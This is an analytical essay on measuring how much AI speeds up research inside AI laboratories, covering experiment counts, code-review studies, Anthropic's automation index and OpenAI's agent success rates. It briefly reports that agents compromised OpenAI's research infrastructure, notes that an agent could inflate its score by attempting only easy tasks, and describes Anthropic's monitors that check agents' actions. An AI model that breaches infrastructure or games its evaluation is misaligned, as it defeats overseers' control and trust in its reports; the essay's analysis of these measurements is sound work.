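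Suppose computing power doubles, the share in use rises from 70% to 90%, and the average experiment becomes a third smaller. The number of experiments then rises almost fourfold. Higher use accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and smaller experiments account for a factor of 1.5, which could be a gain from better code or a loss from less informative tests.

OpenAI doesn't say how much its computing power has grown since 2025, so readers can't adjust the trend for that growth. Codex use rose over the same period, but this is weak evidence that agents caused the increase. Agents and experiments run on the same kind of hardware, so a company with more chips can run more of both, even if the agents contribute nothing to the experiments. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether computing power also explains faster gains in model capabilities.

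The record came at an odd time. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, for its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions on Astra. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models then fell another 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the Astra-class share fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total barely changed.

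If the other models were smaller, the same computing power could have supported more experiments. Some of the August record may therefore reflect a switch from a few large experiments to many small ones. This explanation is speculative, because OpenAI doesn't make the connection and its allocation figures cover only some reinforcement-learning work. But a simple count can't rule it out, because a ten-minute test counts the same as a week-long run.

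Staffing changes can also affect such counts. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributed the increase to hiring and to employees who moved into safety work. Without that explanation, a reader could easily have attributed the increase to AI agents.

OpenAI's November update also lists counts of changed lines of code and research experiments under "outputs", next to its capability index. This groups them with improvements in models, although an experiment can teach nothing and a changed line can make the code worse.

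### A quieter support channel

One of OpenAI's indicators is a decline. The number of new posts per day has fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel where people answer them. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments also saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. (Fortune has several teams stopping.)

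Growth in research activity strengthens this evidence, because running more experiments would normally lead to more questions about broken ones, and so to more posts. OpenAI also found that technical help was among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August, which is consistent with researchers taking their questions to agents.

The decline has other possible explanations. The infrastructure may have become more reliable, or its documentation easier to follow. Researchers may be asking colleagues in private messages instead. OpenAI counted only top-level posts, so the count would also fall if people wrote fewer posts but had longer discussions under them. The restrictions of July and August could have reduced the number of questions by stopping some runs, or increased it by confusing people about the new rules.

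OpenAI could test these explanations by sorting the posts by subject. If agents caused the decline, questions an agent can answer from code and error logs should have fallen much more than questions that need a person's decision, such as requests for access or more computing power. Dividing the number of posts by the number of experiments would also help.

Even if agents caused the whole decline, it would show only that researchers wait less for help, which removes one bottleneck among many. The decline doesn't measure the quality of the help, because a researcher who accepts a wrong answer from an agent doesn't post in the channel either. There may also be a social downside. One Anthropic employee described each small request that now goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration".

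### Code that passes review

The laboratories haven't published enough data to trace additional code to finished work, but two groups of researchers have traced it elsewhere in the software industry.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of AI use.

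The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose use didn't change. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, cancels out anything that affects all developers equally in a given month, such as a holiday or the new target.

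A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, it had reached 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been, according to the researchers' main estimate. The company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by then, so the share of work involving AI was much larger than the increase in output it caused.

The 1.46 is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more because they have more to do. A separate measure, the average effect of adoption, was about 42% in the baseline analysis but only 14% to 18% under two stricter methods. Neither of the lower estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows over time. The company was also unusually favourable to AI,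 with no limits on token use and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

The developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, though some of the fixes may have been for bugs that AI introduced. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

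Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code tokens rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold. Part of this increase occurred because the company was replacing another AI tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out. Even so, the growth in spending would have been a very poor estimate of the growth in output.

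The most worrying results concern review. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly, and they describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The steady revert rate is somewhat reassuring, but developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were now reading less of the code.

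### Code that reaches users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further, to the point where users could install it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used public traces and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each one adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI privately.

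The study covers autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which a developer supervises in real time; and autonomous agents, which work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of the software for users.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
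| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | | 1.3 times |

The headline estimates are a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. Both are sums of effects from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so neither describes a developer followed through all three stages. The estimates may also be somewhat biased, because people often adopt new tools at the start of a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, they found a lasting 23% increase in commits, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

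Among the GitHub developers, interactive agents raised the number of lines changed by 741%, or 8.4-fold, which is very close to Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged lines. Those developers made about twice as many commits but only a fifth more releases. Anthropic's engineers may turn code into finished work at a higher rate, especially since their figure counts only merged code. But an eightfold increase in lines can come with only a small increase in what reaches users.

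Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't increased in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The study also doesn't cover software that businesses build for internal use, which is much closer to the software AI laboratories write.

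For a laboratory, the nearest equivalent of a release is an improvement that is included in a core training run, and none of the figures discussed here counts such improvements.

The two studies also explain growth over time differently. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while He and colleagues link the growth to each developer's accumulated use of AI. But when He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases, so a jump that coincides with a new model is weak evidence that the model caused it.

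### Faster coding and the rest of the work

Amdahl's law, the formula from the first section, gives one explanation for why the gains shrink. In the ten-day example given there, coding took four days. If it becomes eight times faster, it takes half a day while the other six days remain, and the speedup of the whole is

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5

If the figure of eight comes from Anthropic's count of lines of code, it is generous, because the formula requires the speedup on the same work, which is different from the increase in lines written.

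Demirer and colleagues use a more general formula. If one stage produces A times as much as before, and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage produces

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

times as much. Here θ measures how strongly the next stage's output depends on what it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort such as review. When σ is 0.5, this has exactly the form of Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so code is an even poorer substitute for human effort. With θ at 0.4 and A at 8, the next stage gains a factor of only 1.2, and the gain shrinks again at each later stage.

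When AI reduces the time developers spend coding, they can spend more time on review, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge their formula ignores. Companies can also automate review. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, leaving about two-thirds for people or other checks to catch.

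If the team reorganises its work, the 1.5 can be too low or too high. Suppose agents also halve the time needed for three of the six remaining days of work in the example, by monitoring runs and analysing results. The project then takes five days instead of ten, a twofold speedup. Faster coding might also let the team build and compare five versions of an idea instead of one, which would improve the result without shortening the project. But if agent-written code needs an extra day of checking, the project takes seven and a half days, and the speedup falls to 1.3. He and colleagues found signs of this extra checking time. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merging.

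Choosing what to work on can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports rapid growth in the ideas, tools and simulations its staff produce, which now far exceed what it can pursue. Deciding which of them deserve attention took much less work when ideas were harder to try.

Anthropic nevertheless expects compounding acceleration, even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting direction is only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If direction took 5% of the time and agents could speed up everything else without limit, Amdahl's law would allow up to a 20-fold speedup. But a small fraction of the work may take a much larger fraction of the time. Having an agent launch a week-long training run also doesn't make it finish sooner on the same chips.

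## Ratings of how much of the work AI leads

Anthropic's claim that setting direction is a "single-digit fraction" of AI research assumes a list of the kinds of work involved and a way to weight them. Counts of code and experiments don't provide either one. To find out how much of a laboratory's work AI does, someone has to divide the work into kinds and judge AI's role in each.

### A list of research tasks

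Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks each involves. It is too coarse to describe AI research. The closest job to a researcher at an AI company has 15 tasks, and the first, solving problems "involving computer hardware and software", could describe nearly everything such a researcher does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a finer list of over sixty tasks in six phases. The phases are deciding what to work on and where to put resources, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating them. Epoch divides each phase further. Under "run", for example, it has separate categories for monitoring runs in progress, keeping the computing clusters healthy, and keeping released models available to users.

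Epoch compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two when AI seemed likely to take over the parts at very different times. It used especially fine divisions for tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about those.

The list is meant to stop forecasters from extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. When a benchmark score rises, they can check which parts of the job the benchmark covers. But the list describes research as people do it now. Epoch points out that AI systems may never need to write a memo of key takeaways if they have other ways of communicating with each other. Such a task could remain mostly unautomated indefinitely without slowing research.

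### Six levels of automation

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic's index, discussed below, labels these levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column of the table illustrates them with an invented example of an engineer responsible for a training run.

| Level | AI's role | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | The engineer watches the graphs and restarts crashed runs |
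| AL1 | Marginal | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI summarises the logs and suggests causes, and the engineer checks them and writes the fix |
| AL3 | Collaborates | The engineer tells an agent which two causes to test, the agent tests them and writes a fix, and the engineer decides whether to apply it |
| AL4 | Leads | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy overnight, then reviews what it changed |
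| AL5 | Autonomous | Agents watch, repair and restart runs without anyone asking or approving |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the boundary between AL3 and AL4 shows why. At AL3 a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces of work, while at AL4 a person supervises the agent and corrects its course. Two careful raters could disagree about the level of an agent that works all night but wakes the engineer once to ask whether to go back to an earlier version of the model.

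The level also depends on the person. An engineer who comes to trust an agent may stop directing each step, which moves the work from AL3 to AL4 even though the model hasn't changed. So ratings of a company's actual work measure something different from Epoch's ratings, which describe what current AI generally does with a type of task.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measurements, with figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built by examining internal records of work, including messages from its chat system, Slack, and other documentation. Claude produces most of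 the ratings, and the index gives the share of the measured work at each level.

Claude led 26% of the work in August (rated AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, meaning that a person still directed Claude closely in most of Anthropic's research. Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May, which is consistent with these ratings because an agent can write nearly all the code for an AL3 project while a researcher makes the decisions.

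The absence of AL5 ratings depends partly on how the level is defined. Epoch's rubric allows "little or no human involvement" at AL5, while Anthropic's version has no human in the loop. According to Mint, an AI system at AL5 would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. A company that requires a person to sign off on every deployment could never reach that level, however capable its models were. There is separate evidence that the models still fall short. According to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

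AL4 is harder to interpret, because supervision can mean reading every change or glancing at a summary. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Automated monitors check all the agents' actions on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person. Those checks look for dangerous behaviour, and the researcher who gave the agent its task is still responsible for the quality of the work. If the researcher approves the result without reading it, the record may look the same as it would after a careful review. Some of the work rated AL4 may therefore be closer to AL5.

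### Why publish a prototype

Anthropic argues that the public needs to see how fast AI development is moving inside the labs while the world considers slowing it down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown five days earlier. Demand for this information extends beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, notes that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

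Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and suggests that other laboratories publish comparable ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures like these.

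These are good reasons to publish early. A flawed index can still show a trend if its flaws stay the same from month to month, and other companies can't adopt or criticise a method they haven't seen. Outside checks matter especially because a high figure supports Amodei's argument for slowing down and makes Claude look impressive to customers.

### A small change in level, a large change in share

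The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate how much the company's way of working has changed. The figure counts only work that has reached AL4, and a great deal of work can reach that level at about the same time.

Suppose a laboratory does 100 equal pieces of work, and a rater could score each one precisely before rounding to the nearest level. A score from 3.5 up to 4.5 then counts as AL4. The table compares two ways the work could change over six months.

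| Change over six months | Average level | Share at AL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pieces move from 3.4 to 3.6, and 75 stay at 3.0 | 3.10 to 3.15 | 0% to 25% |
| 75 pieces move from 2.6 to 3.4, and 25 stay at 3.4 | 2.80 to 3.40 | 0% to 0% |

In the first row, AI's role hardly grows, but the share at AL4 rises by 25 percentage points. In the second row, the average rises twelve times as much as in the first, but the share at AL4 doesn't change.

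The threshold also affects the shape of the trend. Suppose the levels of a laboratory's work form a bell curve that moves up the scale at a steady speed. If the share above the threshold rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it would reach about 85% after another six months and gain only about 15 more points in the six months after that. The share would rise quickly and then level off, even though the work kept moving up the scale at the same speed. This is not a forecast for Anthropic, whose work may not follow a bell curve, but it shows why nobody should extend the trend from February to August in a straight line.

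Publishing the whole distribution reduces the problem. The August figures already put the average between about 2.96 (if everything below AL3 was at AL0) and 3.26 (if everything below AL4 was at AL3). But the average treats the step from AL1 to AL2 as equal to the step from AL3 to AL4, and the two are unlikely to matter equally to a researcher. Moving from AL1 to AL2 gives the researcher a better assistant, while moving from AL3 to AL4 can free them to work on something else.

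### What "26% of the work" is a percentage of

To turn individual ratings into a share, an index has to decide how much each piece of work counts:

share at AL4 = (total weight of the work at AL4) ÷ (total weight of all the work)

The weights could be the number of tasks, hours of staff time, hours of agent time, computing power or some judgement of importance. Each is defensible, but they can give very different answers. The next table uses invented numbers and changes only the weights, not the ratings.

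| Kind of work | Share that Claude leads | Weight by tasks | Weight by staff hours | Weight by agent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50% | 40% | 15% | 60% |
| Running and analysing experiments | 30% | 35% | 15% | 35% |
| Deciding and designing | 2% | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| **All work** | | **31%** | **13%** | **41%** |

Weighting by staff hours gives the lowest figure because people spend their time on whatever agents can't yet do. As agents improve, staff hours concentrate further on the remaining tasks, so an index weighted this way could stay low even if agents did most of a laboratory's work. Weighting by agent hours can instead overstate how much AI leads. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents therefore accounted for 86% of the combined hours, although Claude led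 only 26% of the research. The two figures cover different groups, since the hours are for the whole company, but the gap shows that running time is a poor measure of who leads.

Computing power is no better as a weight, because it would undercount research that depends more on human expertise. Anthropic has warned that its figures for the computing power it devotes to safety are an imperfect measure of its investment there, because some safety research is of this kind.

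The share can also rise because Claude adds work, as it did with much of Anthropic's merged code. If people lead the same 100 pieces of work as before and Claude leads 35 new ones, Claude leads 26% of the total without taking over any of theirs. The share still helps to show how much people are supervising rather than directing. A commenter on a Redwood Research article therefore went too far in dismissing "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure on the grounds that having AI changes what work a company does.

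A similar question is how to count the new work that agents create for people. Anthropic's employees now do what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring agents that work in sequence. Counting meta-work as research that people lead would lower Claude's share as agents spread, but leaving it out would omit some of the human work needed to use them.

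### What the records miss

Raters can only judge work that was recorded, and Slack records some kinds of work far better than others. Researchers discuss a failed run or a surprising result in a channel, but may not post about an idea they rejected on their own or a decision they made in a meeting. Much routine agent work also goes unmentioned, because a researcher who got the right answer from an agent has nothing to ask colleagues about. These gaps bias the index in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

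The headline figure therefore covers only the measured work. If the records covered 80% of a laboratory's research and Claude led 26% of that part, Claude could have led anywhere from 21% to 41% of all the research, depending on how much of the rest it led.

Coverage can also change over time. Agents at Anthropic now take part in Slack conversations, and an agent that posts a detailed account of every job it finishes leaves a much fuller record than a person who spends an afternoon thinking. If agents posted more in August than in February, AI-led work would make up a larger share of the records even if its share of the research hadn't grown. Anthropic could test for this by interviewing everyone involved in a few projects and comparing their accounts with the records.

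### OpenAI's tokens by phase

In its September post, OpenAI used Epoch's list to sort the tokens from its researchers' coding agents into the six phases, and tracked the totals from January to August. All categories grew, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest in January. OpenAI's finding that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of its agents' output comes from this breakdown.

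Tokens are a poor measure of work because some tasks take more text than others, so that finding doesn't establish Fortune's claim that planning makes up a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off". Suppose a researcher makes ten planning requests, such as which of three experiments to run next, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens. The same researcher makes ten coding requests at 60,000 tokens each. Planning makes up half of the requests but only about 3% of the tokens. The short answers might also be more useful than the long ones, for example if one saves a month of wasted experiments and a long program only redraws a chart.

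OpenAI's breakdown shows how agents' output divides among the phases, while Anthropic's index estimates how much of the work Claude leads. Agents could do all of a laboratory's planning and still use few tokens on it. To convert one figure into the other, OpenAI would need to know how much planning its people do without agents, which token logs don't record. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but it would be equally consistent with researchers asking an agent for a short opinion before every major decision.

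Counting decisions gives planning more weight than counting tokens does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concerned what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished, while execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. These are plans within a single session, far smaller than the choice of a research programme, and most of the users don't work at an AI laboratory. But the result suggests that agents can have a substantial role in planning, which a token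 count would largely hide.

### Checking a model's ratings

The automation index also depends on Claude's judgement, and Claude may misjudge who led a piece of work. It may accept an agent's confident report without question, or miss a correction that the researcher made in person. The low figure for February is somewhat reassuring. Most of the work that month was probably at AL3, and if Claude had wrongly placed even 5% of that work at AL4, the index would have been several per cent instead of under 1%.

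The error rate could still have risen by August. As researchers give agents more freedom, more of the work at AL3 comes close to AL4 and becomes easier to misjudge. Suppose Claude led 22 of every 100 pieces of work in August, and the rater wrongly placed 5% of the other 78, or about four pieces, at AL4. The index would then be 26%. Errors of that size couldn't have produced the whole rise, but they would make it look larger than it was. The figures could also shift if different models rated different months. Anthropic could estimate the errors and correct for them if people independently rated a sample of the work.

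The Claude Code study shows how to check some classifications without relying on anyone's judgement. The model assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analysing data. Anthropic then compared the labels with telemetry, data that the software records automatically, including whether any lines of code were added or deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

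That is strong agreement on a fairly easy question. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because an agent can spend a session trying to fix a fault without changing any code. But the figure doesn't show how often the model gave another label to a session that did change code. It also can't confirm finer distinctions, such as between building a new feature and repairing an old one, since both change code. For the classifiers in general, Anthropic reports that they agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. This is weaker support, because "majority" could mean little more than half and two models may make the same mistakes.

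Telemetry doesn't directly record who made each decision, but it records how many actions Claude took after each prompt. Claude took about eight actions per prompt in sessions where the model judged that users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where it judged that Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The model's judgements about who was in control therefore correspond to a difference in how the sessions ran.

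Anthropic could apply the same test to its automation index by matching rated work to the sessions that produced it. Work at AL4 should have fewer prompts per action and fewer human edits to the result than work at AL3. The test would need to include agents that run in the background without a person in the conversation, because they probably do much of the work closest to AL5. The Claude Code study left these agents out, even though they account for a substantial share of use.

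## How often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them

An agent can lead a piece of work and still get it wrong. OpenAI measures how often researchers get what they asked for by calculating success rates from their real sessions with coding agents. These rates are a closer measure of research progress than counts of tokens or code. But they cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, and researchers choose different tasks as agents improve.

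### From a session to a success rate

OpenAI's September post describes an "agentic classifier", a model that can take several steps to examine a session before judging it. The classifier decides whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed for the same task. OpenAI uses this estimate as a proxy for difficulty, sorting the tasks into bands, such as four to eight hours, and plotting each band's success rate over time.

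For example, a researcher might ask an agent why an evaluation gives different scores on two machines. The agent identifies an outdated software library as a possible cause, updates it and reruns the evaluation, and the scores match. The classifier could count this as a success, because the logs contain the matching scores, and might estimate that a person would have needed three hours. If the researcher had closed the session before the second run finished, the outcome would be uncertain and OpenAI would leave the session out.

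OpenAI includes only tasks for which it can find a "ground truth outcome". This probably favours tasks like restarting a crashed training run, where success is easy to check, over tasks like explaining a surprising result, where the answer may take weeks to confirm.

Agents seem to do much worse when success is hard to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers wrote down the main questions from two of their unpublished AI papers for agents to answer. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of API credits and computing power. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their API budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred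 their own approach. But work like this would be hard for OpenAI's classifier to score at all, so the classifier's success rates are weak evidence of how well agents do it.

The estimates of human time are another weak point. An engineer who wrote a piece of software might fix it in 15 minutes, while an equally skilled newcomer might need half a day, and the September post doesn't specify whose time the classifier estimates. The classifier may also overestimate how long a task would take a person if the agent struggled with it for hours. Failures would then end up in the longer bands, making agents look worse at long tasks and better at short ones than they are. OpenAI could check for this by having the classifier estimate some of the times from the request alone.

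OpenAI also removes chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or users. This is sensible, since a 50% success rate measured on 50 sessions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a few heavy users could otherwise dominate a result. But the longest tasks are probably the rarest, so the filter is most likely to remove evidence about tasks that take several days, which matter most for OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern.

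From January to July, success rates "generally increased" across several bands. The post charts the increase but gives no percentages in the text.

### Outcomes the classifier can't settle

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result considerably. If the classifier finds 50 successes, 20 failures and 30 uncertain outcomes in 100 sessions, the reported rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. The true rate could be as low as 50%, if all the uncertain sessions failed, or as high as 80%, if they all succeeded. With s successes and u uncertain outcomes among n sessions, the true rate lies between

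s/n and (s + u)/n

so the range is as wide as the share of uncertain outcomes. OpenAI's September post doesn't give that share. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, rightly points out that the exclusion limits how broadly readers can interpret the charts.

Excluding uncertain sessions could make agents look better or worse, because a researcher may leave without comment either after getting a good answer or after giving up. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents, METR raises a related problem. If a test lets an agent decline to answer, the agent could raise its success rate among attempted answers by attempting only the tasks it finds easy. METR's remedy is to measure how many tasks the agent answers as well as how many answers are correct, and the same remedy would work for OpenAI's uncertain sessions.

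Uncertain outcomes can also distort a trend. Suppose that 10 of the 30 uncertain sessions above succeeded, so the true success rate is 60%. If OpenAI later improves its logs and the classifier can determine every outcome, the reported rate will fall from 71% to 60% even though the agents perform as before.

### Success with help and without it

OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September post involved at least one intervention. It concluded that agents still need significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

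Longer tasks would need more interventions even if each hour of work were equally difficult, because they offer more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose researchers intervene at random, on average once per eight and a half hours of work, measured by how long a person would take to do it. They would then intervene in just over half of six-hour tasks, but only about 6% of half-hour tasks.

Interventions also differ in importance. A researcher may tell an agent that its whole approach is wrong, remind it where a file is, or ask for something different after seeing the first results. Only the first clearly shows that the agent couldn't have finished alone. To know how much work agents save, one would need to know how much time researchers spend on interventions as well as how many they make.

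OpenAI's November update reports success without human intervention, a stricter standard.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated methodology for this comparison, so the new figures aren't a continuation of the September chart. Whether successes that needed human help are counted could alone make a large difference. If 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded without help in March, and these were less than half of all successes, then more than 26% succeeded in total. This assumes that the two methods otherwise agree, which is doubtful.

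The update opens with the claim that agents complete "nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own". This rate covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, not all such tasks at OpenAI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) makes this clear by calling the tasks "delegated". It also distinguishes the rate from Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, a figure that weights tasks by human working time. If researchers gave agents a tenth of their work and the agents always succeeded, the success rate would be 100%, but agents would have done only a tenth of the work.

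### Large differences between kinds of work

The November update also breaks down success rates by kind of work for 1 August to 18 October. TechRadar gives figures for three broad categories, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds two of the specific tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| **Broad categories** | |
| Communication | 69% |
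| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| **Specific tasks** | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

OpenAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". The differences may partly reflect task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building a training environment.

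The figure for monitoring is hard to interpret. If nothing is wrong with a training run three-quarters of the time, an agent that always reports that all is well would be right 75% of the time but would never catch a problem. Whether it would also score 75% depends on how the classifier treats uneventful sessions. It would be more informative to measure the share of real problems that agents catch and how often they raise false alarms.

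Errors can also stay hidden until after the session. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the session may still look like a success that needed no intervention. This is most likely with code that nobody runs at full scale right away.

### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

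Task selection, the choice of which tasks researchers give to agents, can make the overall success rate fall even when agents improve at every kind of task.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on long tasks | 30% | 45% |
| Long tasks as a share of the total | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall success** | **78%** | **65%** |

The overall rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of task:

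Before: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

After: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Keeping the mix of tasks fixed removes the effect. Applying the new success rates to the old mix gives an overall rate of 85%, a gain of seven points. Applying the old success rates to the new mix gives 54%, which is 11 points below the actual new rate, so the gain is 11 points. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because the agents improved more on long tasks, which make up more of the new mix.

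OpenAI avoids the most serious part of this problem by publishing a separate rate for each band, but tasks within a band still vary in difficulty. A three-hour task could involve watching a training run or writing code to serve a model, and agents are about three times as likely to succeed at the first as at the second. The tasks in a band can therefore become easier or harder even if their estimated lengths stay the same.

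There is evidence for changes in both directions. In September, OpenAI listed technical help and monitoring runs among the fast-growing uses of agents, and in November these two had the highest published success rates of any specific tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 75% of such tasks and 30% of everything else. If the easier tasks grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises nine points, from 39% to 48%, although the agents haven't improved at anything. OpenAI reported a 23-point rise for two-to-four-hour tasks. A shift of this kind could explain part of that rise, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. The effect on two-to-four-hour tasks may also be small, because most technical questions probably take a person less than two hours.

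On the other hand, OpenAI found that researchers were handing over more long and high-level tasks. As researchers come to trust agents, they may give them problems they would previously have kept for themselves. If these are harder than the other tasks in the same band, the reported rates understate how much the agents have improved.

In its November update, OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae. OpenAI doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of better models, and no one else can do so from the published figures.

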